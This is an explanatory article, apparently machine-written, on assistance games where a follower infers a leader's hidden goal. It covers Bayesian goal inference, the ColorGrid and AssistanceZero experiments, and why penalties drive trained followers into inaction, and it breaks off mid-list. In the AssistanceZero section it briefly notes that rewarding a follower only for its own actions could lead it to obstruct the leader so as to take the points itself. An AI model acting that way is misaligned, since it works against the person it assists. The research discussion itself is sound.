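# Leader-follower games with hidden goals: how an assistant infers and adapts to an objective it cannot see

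## A game in which only one partner knows the goal

In a leader-follower game with a hidden goal, two players work towards the same objective, but only one of them knows what it is. For example, a mother is laying the table while her son tries to help. She knows whether they are having cereal or soup, but she hasn't told him. When she takes two bowls from the cupboard, he learns nothing, since both meals need bowls. When she reaches for the cereal, he can fetch the milk with some confidence. If he had fetched it earlier, he might have had to carry it back. If she then finds the cereal box empty and switches to soup, he has to infer the change from her actions alone.

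Researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics study this game because a machine assistant is often in the son's position. The mother is the *leader*, also called the human, the principal or the main agent, and she usually stands for a human user. The son is the *follower*, also called the assistant, the helper or the robot. The two have no conflict of interest, so all the difficulty comes from what the follower doesn't know.

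### States, actions and a shared reward

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wrote the game down in a form that later work has largely kept. It has these parts:

- a set of world states $s$, which both players see (the table and what stands on it);
- a set of actions for the leader, $a^L$, and another for the follower, $a^F$, which need not be the same;
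- a transition rule $T(s' \mid s, a^L, a^F)$, which gives the probability of each next state;
- a set $\Theta$ of possible goals, of which one, $\theta$, is the true one, and only the leader sees it;
- a reward function $R(s, a^L, a^F; \theta)$, a single number that counts for both players;
- a starting distribution over states and goals, familiar to both players, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

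The game begins with a random starting state and a random goal $\theta$, which only the leader sees. At each step, both players observe the state and choose their actions simultaneously. They then receive the reward and see each other's actions, and the game moves to its next state. The best pair of strategies maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards. Because the reward depends on $\theta$, the follower's actions are rewarded according to a goal it cannot see.

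### Where the game comes from

Two years earlier, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) had described nearly the same situation from the follower's side in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*. Their earlier conference paper of the same title had already treated the user's goals as hidden. The 2014 paper starts from the Markov decision process, the standard model of one agent acting in a world whose next state depends only on the present state and the action. It adds the user's goal, which the assistant cannot observe, and calls the result a hidden-goal Markov decision process. The user picks a goal from a finite list, such as dishes to cook or folders to open. The user and assistant then take turns, and the assistant may always choose to do nothing.

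In one of their tests, a user walks through a grid of 49 squares, with a door on every side of every square, to fetch wood, food or gold. The assistant tries to open the right door ahead of her. With twelve graduate students as users, the assistant saved a little over half of the user's actions. An assistant opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and one that knew the goal would have saved 78%. Watching the user therefore gave the assistant roughly half the improvement over random door-opening that knowing the goal would have given.

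Fern and colleagues treat the user as part of the environment, with a fixed way of behaving for each goal regardless of what the assistant believes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead treat her as a player. They started from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers the reward a person is pursuing from their actions, and saw two flaws in using it for assistance. The first is that a robot observing a person make coffee should not learn to seek coffee for itself, which is easy to fix by scoring the robot on the human's reward. The second is harder to fix. Someone who makes coffee efficiently often teaches the task poorly, so a person who knows that a robot is watching may do better to act differently.

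In their example, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, with $\theta$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta = 0.51$. Working alone, the human would make two paperclips, for a reward of 1.02. A robot that infers from this that she prefers paperclips makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, she gives up 0.02, but a robot that infers she values them about equally makes 50 of each, worth 50. The shared reward gives her a reason to teach the robot, without a separate teaching objective.

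The 2016 formulation also made the mathematics more manageable. Fern and colleagues had proved that finding the follower's best plan is PSPACE-complete (very hard in the worst case), even when nothing in the world itself is random. The general problem is harder still when both players hold private information. In this game, however, the leader's only secret is $\theta$, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used that to reduce the search for the best pair of strategies to a planning problem for a single agent that sees only part of the world. The follower can therefore play optimally using only the current state and its *belief*, a probability for each possible goal, without remembering the full history of play.

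The shorter name *assistance games* has since replaced "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". Hadfield-Menell (2021) uses the new name in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* and takes the 2016 game, with one human principal and one robot, as the base case.

### Two meanings of "leader"

In these games, the leader is the partner who knows the goal, whoever moves first. *ColorGrid* (2025), a grid game in which two agents collect coloured blocks and only one colour earns points, uses the term the same way. In the older economic model named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who published it in 1934, the leader is instead the firm that commits first, and the follower observes that choice and responds.

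The player who moves first is often also the one who knows the goal. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), the human acts first at every step, and the robot sees her action before it responds. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2021) reverses the order. In its example, a human walks through a maze to a target, and a learner that doesn't know the target can unlock doors. At the start of each episode, the learner commits to a policy, which in effect sets the maze layout, and only then does the human choose her route. The learner is therefore the Stackelberg leader, even though it doesn't know the goal. Moving first also helps it learn, because the human's route reveals more about her target in a layout where different targets call for different routes than in one where every route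 starts down the same corridor.

### What the follower gets to see

"The follower doesn't know the goal" can describe three different situations, and papers do not always keep them apart.

In the strictest version of the game, the follower sees only states and actions. Both players in the 2016 game receive the reward, but the robot's policy may depend only on past states and actions, so the robot cannot use the reward as evidence. Kleine Büning and colleagues state explicitly that their learner neither knows nor observes the rewards.

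A follower that sees the reward as well as the leader's actions has a second source of evidence about the goal. Suppose two goals are equally likely and the leader's actions fit both equally well. A follower that sees only the actions stays at fifty-fifty for as long as this continues. If it also sees the reward, it can try one kind of help and tell from the result which goal is right. It is therefore easy to misjudge a paper's result if its summary omits the reward. In the abstract of *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), the assistant observes only the human's actions. In the formal model, it also learns the reward for the pair of actions just played after each round, but not what any other action would have earned.

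Somebody can also tell the follower the goal. This leaves an ordinary planning problem, in which the players act as what Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call a centralised "hive mind". Researchers mostly use this condition as a benchmark, like the all-knowing door-opener above. In the delayed specification game of *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the human can communicate the whole reward function in a single turn, but the assistant learns the true function only after some time. Until then, a good assistant balances the reward it expects now against its ability to serve a range of goals later.

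Assistants often learn about the goal from more than one source. The follower in *ColorGrid* sees only the board and the leader's movements during play, but the shared reward shapes its policy during training. The assistant described by Fern and colleagues records which goal the user reached after each episode and uses this to refine its model of her habits. The formal versions compare as follows.

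| Version | Who acts first | What the follower sees during play | Can the goal change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fern and colleagues | the players alternate | states and actions | not within an episode |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | both at once | states and actions | no |
| Kleine Büning and colleagues | the follower commits first | the leader's full policy, or one run of play | no |
| Ananthakrishnan and colleagues | the leader | the leader's action, then the reward | yes, every round |
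| Lazarski and Fernández Fisac | the leader | states and actions | no |

### Two ways of paying for ignorance

A follower that doesn't know the goal will lose some reward, but it can do so at two quite different times.

The *training exploration cost* arises while the follower is still learning its policy. A follower that learns by trial and error starts without knowing which actions help, so it makes mistakes as it finds out. Under the standard rules of *ColorGrid*, a block of the right colour earns one point and a block of either wrong colour loses one, so a block picked at random loses a third of a point on average. If training takes place in a simulator, no user suffers from these mistakes, but they still affect which habits the follower learns.

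The *in-task exploration cost* arises within a single interaction, and even a perfectly trained follower incurs it. The son incurs it when he waits, when he asks, and when he brings milk to a table set for soup. Theorists call the sum of such losses over many rounds *regret*. Waiting for more certainty can also reduce how much an assistant helps. Fern and colleagues tested two assistants in a simulated kitchen with eight recipes. One waited until it assigned a high probability to a single dish, and it saved 54% of the cooks' actions. The other stepped in sooner and saved 64%. There were only twelve cooks, and the spread around each average was ten points or more, so I would not put much weight on the difference.

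When unhelpful offers do no harm, the number of mistakes the follower can make during the task is limited. Suppose the leader ignores unhelpful offers and always accepts good ones, and the follower offers whatever suits the largest share of the goals that are still possible. Each refusal then rules out at least half of the remaining probability, so with $N$ equally likely goals there can be at most $\log_2 N$ refusals, or three for eight goals and ten for about a thousand. Fern and colleagues proved this for opening doors and for suggesting folders, where a wrong guess makes no extra work for the user. When wrong help does damage, even a few mistakes can be serious.

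### From actions to a belief

To work back from actions to goals, the follower needs a model of how goals lead to actions. It would be a mistake to assume that the leader always takes the best action available. One slip on her part would then give her true goal a probability of zero, and no later evidence could bring it back. The usual assumption is that she is *noisily rational*: she takes better actions more often, but not always. In symbols,

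$$P(a \mid s, \theta) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a;\theta))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a';\theta))}$$

Here $Q(s,a;\theta)$ is the total reward she can expect if she takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts well from then on, given goal $\theta$. $\beta$ sets how reliably she chooses good actions. At $\beta = 0$ she acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows she concentrates on the best actions. With two actions, the probabilities depend only on $\beta$ times the difference in their values. If that product is 1.39, she takes the better action four times as often as the worse one, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2.

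The formula does not specify whether the leader expects help. Fern and colleagues compute $Q$ as if there were no assistant. A follower that interprets actions this way is a *literal* follower, and it has difficulty telling two goals apart when the same action is best for both. Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2011), in *CAPIR*, instead assume that the leader expects the best possible response from her helper and plays her part in their joint plan.

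Either way, Bayes' rule does the rest. Write $b_{t-1}(\theta)$ for the belief before the leader's latest action $a_t$. The new belief is

$$b_t(\theta) = \frac{P(a_t \mid s_t, \theta)\; b_{t-1}(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(a_t \mid s_t, \theta')\; b_{t-1}(\theta')}$$

After the leader acts, the follower gives more weight to the goals that made the action likely and less to the others. In this method, called *inverse planning*, the follower predicts how a person with each goal would plan and compares the predictions with what it saw.

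The rule as it stands takes for granted that the leader keeps one goal throughout. Fern and colleagues made that assumption and left changes of intention to future work. Nguyen and colleagues had already dropped it, in a computer game where a dog helps a human player corner three ghosts in a maze. Players change their minds about which ghost to chase, so the dog's program allows for that before each new observation. Let $\sigma(\theta' \to \theta)$ be the probability that a leader with goal $\theta'$ moves to goal $\theta$ between one step and the next. In their illustration she keeps her target 80% of the time and switches 20% of the time. The program first spreads the old belief out,

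$$\bar{b}_t(\theta) = \sum_{\theta'} \sigma(\theta' \to \theta)\; b_{t-1}(\theta')$$

and then applies Bayes' rule with $\bar{b}_t$ in place of $b_{t-1}$. In *NOPA* (2023), which deals with assistants in the home, the switching rule is more general still: the chance of a new goal may depend on the state of the world and on what the helper has just done.

Twenty graduate students played the ghost game with the program as the dog and with a human expert as the dog, not knowing which was which. On the three simplest of the five levels, finishing times with the program were close to those with the human. The program did worse on the fourth, where one path through the maze could lead to any of the three ghosts. It started out considering all three equally likely and took several turns to find the right one, while the human expert was quicker. The program's calculation wasn't at fault, since a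 follower cannot infer which goal the leader has from an action that fits every goal equally well.

Both groups have the follower calculate how good each helpful action would be under each goal, weight those values by its belief about the goal, and take the action with the highest average. This method treats all doubt as if it would vanish after the next step, so it assigns no value to an action taken only to learn more about the goal.

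### Five actions one way, then a change

In the table example, breakfast and soup are equally likely at the start, and each of the mother's actions points to the right meal with probability 0.8 and to the wrong one with probability 0.2. One follower assumes she never changes her mind, while another allows a 10% chance that she switches meals before each action. Both see five actions that point to breakfast, followed by a run that points to soup.

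| Action observed | Belief in breakfast, fixed goal | Belief in breakfast, 10% switch |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| breakfast, 1st | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| breakfast, 2nd | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| breakfast, 3rd | 0.985 | 0.95 |
| breakfast, 4th | 0.996 | 0.96 |
| breakfast, 5th | 0.999 | 0.96 |
| soup, 1st | 0.996 | 0.63 |
| soup, 2nd | 0.985 | 0.27 |
| soup, 3rd | 0.94 | 0.11 |
| soup, 4th | 0.80 | 0.05 |
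| soup, 5th | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| soup, 6th | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The fixed-goal column is easiest to follow as odds. Each breakfast action multiplies the odds on breakfast by four, and each soup action divides them by four. After five breakfast actions the odds are 1,024 to 1. Five soup actions bring them back to even, and a sixth pushes the belief in breakfast below one half. After twenty breakfast actions, it would take twenty-one soup actions to do the same, so the longer this follower has been right, the longer it keeps fetching milk after the mother has started on soup.

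Before the second action, the other follower's belief that the goal is breakfast stands at 0.80. Allowing for a switch lowers it to 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.74, and Bayes' rule then raises it to 0.92 when the leader takes another breakfast action. Because allowing for a switch lowers the belief each time, it levels out at about 0.964, however many breakfast actions follow. The remaining doubt means that two soup actions are enough to make soup the more likely goal, whether they come after five breakfast actions or fifty.

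This follower can be misled by a few stray actions. A mother who is still making breakfast will take a soup-like action one time in five, and a single one lowers the follower's belief in breakfast from 0.96 to 0.63. Two in a row, which have a probability of 0.04, leave it believing that she is making soup. The same two actions would barely change the fixed-goal follower's belief.

How much this matters depends on how harmful a mistake is. If the right help gains one point and the wrong help loses three, helping gains points on average once the belief passes 0.75, and both followers can start after the first action. If the wrong help loses thirty points, the belief has to pass 0.968. The fixed-goal follower reaches that level at the third action, and will be badly wrong if the mother has changed her mind. The follower that allows for switches never reaches it, however many actions of this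 kind it watches. It would need to see a more revealing action or hear from her what she wants.

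## ColorGrid: what learning costs when mistakes are penalised

Designers gave the followers described so far a list of possible goals and a formula for how the leader acts. In *ColorGrid* (January 2025), the follower starts with neither and has to learn from reward alone that the leader's movements are worth watching. Under the standard scoring, it learned to avoid every block. Even under more lenient scoring, it did worse than the simple rule of going for the colour the leader last collected.

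### The game on the grid

The board has 32 by 32 cells, and about a tenth of them hold a block in one of three colours, roughly 34 blocks of each. Leader and follower move one cell at a time and collect a block by stepping onto it. A new block of the same colour then appears on a random empty cell. At any moment, collecting one colour earns points and collecting either of the other two loses them. Both agents share the result, whoever collects the block. Their networks receive the same view of the board, but the leader's also receives the current goal colour, while the follower's receives zeros in its place.

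At every step there is a 1 in 32 chance that the program redraws the goal colour. One redraw in three lands on the colour that was already the goal, so the chance of a real change is 2/3 × 1/32, or 1 in 48. The goal therefore switches about every 48 steps, and a scored run of 128 steps contains two or three switches. Nobody announces them. The researchers left out any channel for messages on purpose, because a person receiving care at home, for example, may have no time to describe each new goal. (Another system, CLIPS, does add instructions to the actions its follower observes.)

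### Learning by trial and error

The researchers trained their agents with *independent proximal policy optimisation*, or independent PPO. Each agent has its own neural network, which takes in the agent's view of the board and outputs a probability for each of the four moves and an estimate of future reward. After the agent plays 128 steps in each of 16 copies of the game, training makes a move more likely if more reward followed than the network had estimated, and less likely if less did. A cap on each update keeps the move probabilities from changing too much at once. "Independent" means that each agent learns from its own experience and treats its partner as part of the environment.

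The method has no component that represents the leader's goal or predicts her actions. The follower's network has a memory, so it could track which colour she took last, but it will do so only if that has led to more reward.

In the main test, the leader was a network that the researchers had trained and then frozen. It scored about as well as a leader that uses A*, a standard shortest-path method, to reach the nearest block of the right colour. The follower therefore had a competent and consistent leader to learn from, which a person might not be.

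### What a random block is worth

The average loss of a third of a point for a random block applies only to the standard scoring of +1 and −1. In general, if the right colour earns $g$ points and a wrong one costs $\ell$, a random block is worth on average

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\,g - \tfrac{2}{3}\,\ell .$$

Once the follower has some evidence, taking a block that has probability $p$ of being the right colour raises the score on average if $p\,g > (1-p)\,\ell$, that is, if $p$ exceeds $\ell/(g+\ell)$. The researchers trained a new follower under each of three scoring rules.

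| Right / wrong block | Average value of a random block | Break-even chance | What the follower learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 / −1 | +2/3 | 1/5 | to take every block in its path |
| +2 / −1 | 0 | 1/3 | to take the right colour often, with some wrong blocks |
| +1 / −1 | −1/3 | 1/2 | to take no blocks |

Under the first rule, a follower that takes every block gains points on average, but far fewer than it could. With blocks on a tenth of the cells, the nearest block of any colour is about two steps away, and the nearest of a particular colour is three or four. A follower that takes every block therefore earns roughly two thirds of a point every two steps. One that could identify the goal colour would earn roughly four points every three or four steps, over three times as much. The follower never learned to do this because its early habit already earned points, which left it little incentive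 to attend to the leader.

Under +2/−1, a follower gains nothing on average whether it takes every block or none, so it can gain only by telling the colours apart. This is probably why the follower partly followed the leader in this setting and no other. It still collected wrong blocks, which *ColorGrid* describes as unacceptable for a helper whose mistakes have serious consequences.

The researchers ran each setting only once, with the same random seed, so the table shows possible outcomes but not how often they occur. They regard +1/−1 as the most realistic of the three, arguing that most random actions in the real world do harm and only a few help. Most of their later experiments try to get a follower to act under that rule.

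### From costly mistakes to inaction

A follower that could already infer the goal from the leader's moves would do well under +1/−1 rewards. At the start of training, though, the follower moves more or less at random and loses a point on most of the blocks it steps on. Now and then it happens to take a block of the same colour soon after the leader does, but *ColorGrid* suggests that this is too rare to outweigh the losses. Training therefore makes the follower less likely to step on blocks, which also gives it fewer chances to learn that some of them earn a point.

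Watching the leader does not make up for this. *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ndousse, Eck and colleagues, 2020) had reported the same problem in Goal Cycle, the game whose network design *ColorGrid* adapted. An agent visits several tiles in a hidden order, earning one point for the first tile and for each correct one after that, and losing 1.5 points for a wrong one. Every plain PPO learner stopped after its first tile, even when experts on the same board were showing the correct order. In the basic form of this training, each update is the learner's own reward multiplied by a term for its own actions. If a novice earns nothing in an episode, the update is therefore zero, however instructive the expert's behaviour was.

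Removing the penalty didn't solve the problem either, because the novices then didn't need the experts and never learned to follow them. The penalty gives a learner a reason to watch others, but it also discourages the experimenting that would let the learner discover that watching helps. The followers trained under +4/−1 had too little reason to watch the leader, while those trained under +1/−1 were too discouraged from experimenting.

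Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, worked out the mathematics of a similar collapse in language models. A model earns 1 point for a correct answer, loses $\lambda$ for a wrong one and gets 0 for declining to answer. It should answer whenever its chance of being right exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which at $\lambda = 1$ is the same one half as in the grid game. Training may not lead it there. Let $q$ be the probability that the model answers and $m$ the average gain from answering. The training signal that reaches this choice is proportional to

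$$q(1-q)\,m .$$

If $m$ is negative on average, $q$ falls. The factor $q(1-q)$ is 0.25 at $q = 0.5$ but only about 0.01 at $q = 0.01$. The signal is therefore about twenty-five times weaker once the model has almost stopped answering, even on questions where answering would now raise its score. As $q$ falls, the average score rises from below zero towards zero, so the training curve appears to show improvement.

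Their proof requires that answering everything loses points on average, and that the model's decisions on different questions depend on shared parameters. If each question had its own parameter, losses on hard questions would not affect decisions on easy ones. The grid game under +1/−1 meets similar conditions. Collecting a random block loses a third of a point on average, and a single network controls how the follower responds to all three colours, so penalties for one colour can make it avoid the others. The proof covers a single choice between answering and declining, not a series of moves across a board, so it explains the follower's behaviour only by analogy.

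Very small penalties can have the same effect. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, trained six kinds of network to find an invisible path across a grid, where a step off the path sends the agent back to the start. Without a penalty, the networks succeeded in 6 to 20% of test episodes. The researchers then subtracted 1/128 of a point for each step off the path, against a reward of 1 for success. The best possible strategy stayed the same, but each network's average success rate over ten seeds fell to zero.

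Adding a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations let the two best networks succeed in more than half of the episodes despite the penalty, while a network without memory stayed at or near zero. *ColorGrid* did not try such a bonus. It might keep a follower moving, but a follower in the grid game also has to try the right colour soon after the leader reveals it, and a novelty bonus does not specifically reward that.

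### Copying the last colour

The simple rule beat every trained follower, and the arithmetic of the switches shows why it works so well. Suppose the leader has just collected a block of the goal colour. After $k$ more steps, the chance that no redraw has taken place is $(31/32)^k$, and in that case the colour is certainly still right. If there has been a redraw, all three colours are equally likely. The chance that the leader's last colour is still the goal is therefore

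$$P(k) = \left(\tfrac{31}{32}\right)^{k} + \tfrac{1}{3}\left[1 - \left(\tfrac{31}{32}\right)^{k}\right] = \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3}\left(\tfrac{31}{32}\right)^{k} .$$

| Steps since the leader's pick-up | Chance the colour is still right | Average value of a block at +1 / −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | +1.00 |
| 5 | 0.90 | +0.80 |
| 10 | 0.82 | +0.64 |
| 20 | 0.69 | +0.37 |
| 30 | 0.59 | +0.18 |
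| 43 | 0.50 | +0.01 |
| 60 | 0.43 | −0.13 |

The chance stays above the break-even point of one half for 43 steps. A copying follower rarely relies on information that old, because a competent leader collects a new block every few steps. After a switch, the follower keeps chasing the old colour only until the leader reaches her first block of the new one. With two or three switches in a run, the follower collects a few wrong blocks.

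Each pick-up resets the follower's belief to near certainty, and the belief then drifts back towards one third. In the breakfast example, the mother's actions were much weaker evidence, because each pointed to the wrong meal one time in five.

How well copying works depends on the size of the penalty. Under +4/−1 and +2/−1, copying never loses points on average, because the chance that the leader's last colour is still right never falls below one third. If the penalty for a wrong block were 3 points instead of 1, that colour would be worth acting on for 14 steps. With a 9-point penalty this would fall to 5 steps, and with a 30-point penalty to one step, which is too short to reach most blocks. A careful follower would then have to watch where the leader is heading before she reaches a block.

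The comparison between the rule and the trained followers was somewhat uneven. The copying follower used A* to find its path, and it was programmed with the knowledge that colour matters and that the leader's pick-ups reveal the colour. A trained follower had to learn all of this. *ColorGrid* also describes the rule in two ways: the follower either goes for the colour the leader last picked up, or learns the true goal colour whenever she picks up a block. These differ if the leader steps on a wrong block on her way, and then the second version gives the follower slightly more information than it could see. Still, the rule scored well over 100 random seeds, so the board contains enough information for a follower to help well, but Independent PPO failed to learn how to use it.

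### Making early mistakes cheap

The researchers tried two main remedies. With *penalty annealing*, wrong blocks carried no penalty for the first 4 million of 80 million training steps. The penalty then rose steadily, reaching its full size at 10 million. A random block still gains points on average as long as the penalty is below half a point, so the agents had about 7 million steps to practise before indiscriminate collecting began to lose points.

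The other remedy, a *goal-prediction loss*, gives the network an additional task. An extra output guesses the current goal colour, and training adds to the quantity it minimises

$$-\kappa \log \hat{c},$$

where $\hat{c}$ is the probability that the network gave to the true colour and $\kappa$ is a weight, set to 0.2. A network that guesses evenly among the three colours pays about 0.22, and one that gives the true colour 90% pays about 0.02. This pushes the network to keep information about the goal in the layers that also choose the moves. The weight needs care, since doubling it to 0.4 made performance worse.

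The researchers tested the two remedies separately and together under the +1/−1 rule, with three seeds for each combination. Scores are net reward over 128 steps.

| Penalty annealing | Goal-prediction loss | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 48.8 |
| yes | no | 32.8 |
| no | yes | −0.7 |
| no | no | −1.0 |

Both agents knew the goal in all of these runs, so they had nothing to infer, but without annealing they still ended up avoiding blocks. Two agents moving at random would step on about 25 blocks in 128 steps and lose around eight points, so a score of −1.0 means the trained agents had learned to avoid blocks almost entirely.

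An agent that receives the goal colour as an input gets three numbers, and it still has to learn by experiment what they mean. Until it does, it loses a third of a point on average for each random block it collects, just like an agent without the information. Telling the agent the goal therefore removes the need to explore within a task, but not the penalties for exploring during training. The goal-prediction loss barely changed the score on its own, even though it made the network represent the colour explicitly. It helped once annealing had given the agents a reason to act. When only 5% of the cells held blocks, agents trained with annealing alone stopped collecting as soon as the penalty began to rise, while agents trained with both annealing and the goal-prediction loss recovered.

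*RLVP* (2026) describes a more extreme form of the same failure, called the "inaction trap". When training includes a penalty and no reward for the outcome, the policy's success rate falls to zero on every seed. The paper recommends letting the outcome reward drive learning and pairing each penalty with credit for the behaviour that should replace the mistake, but notes that this credit can only reinforce behaviour the policy tries. The agents in the grid game had an outcome reward throughout, but without annealing they stopped trying before they had learned to earn it.

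### Hiding the goal again

These remedies worked less well on a follower that didn't know the goal. When one agent learned faster than the other, it cleared the goal blocks around its partner, and the slower agent ended up collecting nothing. To keep the agents apart, the researchers penalised them whenever they came within ten steps of each other. The follower then explored while wrong blocks carried no penalty, but stopped collecting as soon as the penalty for wrong blocks began to rise.

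ColorGrid also tested small rewards and penalties for coming near blocks, so that the follower would get feedback at almost every step. The follower still performed poorly. Two thirds of the blocks are the wrong colour, so when a follower approaches them without knowing the goal, most of the extra feedback is negative.

A *warm start* was more promising. The researchers trained an agent for 80 million steps with the goal visible, then used its network as the starting point for a follower that could not see the goal. This follower scored better than one trained from scratch. It already knew how to collect one colour and avoid the others, so it only had to work out which colour to collect. *ColorGrid* gives no score for this comparison, so it is unclear how much of the gap to the copying rule the warm start closed.

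Other work suggests separating the two tasks completely. A contribution to the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) considers a follower that brings food or water to a leader. It proposes that the follower first predict her goal from her actions and then use the prediction as an input to its policy, but it reports no results. Che and colleagues found a loosely similar fix for language models. Their model always produces an answer and a confidence level. Training rewards accurate confidence, and a threshold for withholding answers is applied only when the model is in use. Because the model answers throughout training, it keeps learning which answers are right.

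A follower in the grid game could likewise guess the leader's colour at every step of training, when a wrong guess loses no points, and act only when its confidence passes the break-even point. The goal-prediction output already produces such a guess, but the follower doesn't use a confidence threshold to decide when to act. Training the guess also requires someone to supply the true goal as a label, which is easy in a simulator but much harder in a home. The prediction loss that Ndousse and colleagues used needs no labels, because their network predicts what it will see next. In most of their runs with this loss, the novices ended up outscoring the experts. They had learned to wait while an expert made the penalised mistakes and to follow once the right order was clear. AssistanceZero avoids some of these difficulties by having the follower plan its help instead of relying on model-free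 training.

### Was the changing goal to blame?

The researchers compared switch probabilities of 0, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 per step to find out how much the switches mattered. The rewards hardly differed, so they concluded that the game is hard for independent PPO for other reasons too, such as scarce rewards. The result supports this conclusion. When the goal never changes, a follower can succeed without watching the leader by learning which colour is rewarded, but their follower failed even in that case.

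The test is less informative about how hard it is to track a changing goal. A follower that had learned to read the leader should do very well at a switching probability of 0 and badly at 0.25, where the leader's last colour stops being a good guess within five steps. Equal scores suggest that the follower made no use of the leader's pick-ups at any setting, in which case faster switching could not lower its score. The four probabilities tested did not include the default of about 2%. *ColorGrid* also speculates that the follower might learn roughly when a switch is due, but the chance of a switch is the same at every step, so the time since the last switch does not help predict the next.

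These results all come from one learning algorithm with largely fixed settings, and from at most three seeds per trained configuration. No person played the leader. The researchers chose to run many different experiments rather than repeat a few, so small differences between variants may be noise. The collapse under a full penalty is more credible because it appeared in several of their set-ups and in the work on other tasks.

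### A similar test in a kitchen

Independent PPO can learn the follower's part under more favourable conditions. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) introduced a cooking game with a layout in which only one of two cooks can see the recipe. The other has to infer it from the ingredients her partner carries and puts in the pot. After each delivery, the game draws again from two possible recipes. A correct dish earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20, so a blind guess scores zero on average, as it does under +2/−1 in the grid game. During the first part of training, the cooks also earned small rewards for useful steps towards the current recipe, which reduced the net loss from early experiments.

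Pairs that had trained together scored 172 on average over ten runs, but pairs of cooks from different training runs averaged only 36. Recordings from the game's various layouts show that pairs signal through private habits, such as placing an ingredient on a particular counter, which a stranger doesn't understand. In this layout, however, much of the loss apparently occurred because unfamiliar partners led the cooks into situations they had never practised. When training episodes began from a wider variety of situations, the score with strangers rose to 112, while the score with the original partner barely changed, at 170.

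*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, October 2026) reported new results on the same layout, using a view centred on each cook. Independent PPO now scored 168 with its own partner and 104 with strangers. The paper's method shows each cook which parts of the scene its partner's network is attending to, and trains both to attend to objects that matter for the task. It scored 143 with its own partner and 132 with strangers. Independent PPO's average with strangers is uncertain by about 18 points over 12 seeds, so the new method's 28-point advantage is encouraging but not secure. The method also gives the follower a signal that the grid game does not provide. Benintendi and colleagues tested it only with artificial partners, whose attention can be read directly from the network. With a person, it would need some other way to tell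 where she is looking.

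## AssistanceZero: planning help with one of very many possible buildings

The follower in the grid game had to distinguish only three goals, and it still didn't learn to use the leader's movements. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tests a follower in a game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. In this simplified version of Minecraft, a person builds a house from a plan that only she can see, while the follower watches and tries to help. Trial-and-error training again produced a follower that built almost nothing. With the paper's new method, also called AssistanceZero, the follower predicted what the leader was building, planned from that prediction, and built about a quarter of the average house.

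### The building game

The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each holding one of ten block types, including air. The leader and follower act at the same time, and at every step each can wait, move one cell, break a block, or place a block of any type. This gives over 20,000 possible actions, though only a few are valid at any moment because players can reach only nearby cells.

The houses come from an earlier project in which people built whatever house they liked. The researchers shrank the larger ones to fit and set some aside, so the follower is tested only on houses it hasn't practised on. These houses are far more regular than random piles of blocks, so a few of the leader's actions can reveal a lot. The follower can give some kinds of help with little information. For example, it can dig out the foundation once the leader has outlined it. To help with decorations, it needs to know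 the design much more exactly.

Let $d(s,\theta)$ be the smallest number of place and break actions that would turn the current world $s$ into the finished house $\theta$. If a step leads to the new world $s'$, both players receive

$$R = d(s,\theta) - d(s',\theta).$$

A correct action therefore earns one point and an incorrect one loses a point, as under the strictest scoring in the grid game. (The paper prints the two terms the other way round, but its text makes clear that correct actions earn the point.)

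### Why model-free training fell short

The researchers first tried PPO, the algorithm from the grid game. PPO is *model-free*: it learns which actions to take from the rewards that follow them, without learning to predict what will happen next. An agent trained using PPO with the plan in view completed 99% of the average house within ten minutes. But a follower that couldn't see the plan, trained using PPO with a memory, didn't help the leader.

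Laidlaw and colleagues attribute PPO's difficulty to noise in the reward. The follower's score depends partly on what the leader does, which the follower controls only indirectly. Even a sensible guess about the house sometimes loses a point, and episodes of up to 1,500 steps make it harder to tell which actions earned which rewards. PPO has to use this signal to learn simultaneously how to predict the house and how to act on the prediction. Early in training, the clearest pattern is that placing and breaking blocks usually loses points, so the follower learns to do very little, as in *ColorGrid*.

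Three changes helped slightly. The follower did better without its memory, and better still when rewarded only for its own actions. The researchers warn that this second change could be dangerous, because it gives a follower a reason to stop the leader from building so that it can collect the points itself. They also added a temporary training term that favoured the right type of block, regardless of where the follower placed it. With all three changes, the follower built 7% of the house.

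Adding the goal-prediction loss lowered the best PPO follower's share of the house from 7% to 3%, although the same loss had helped in the grid game once early mistakes did little harm.

### Replacing the list of goals

AssistanceZero adapts AlphaZero, the program that learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level. AlphaZero looks ahead by simulating possible moves, which it can do because the rules tell it what each move leads to and who has won. In the building game, the next state depends on what the leader does, and the reward depends on a house the follower can't see. The follower's network therefore takes in the history of states and actions and produces four outputs:

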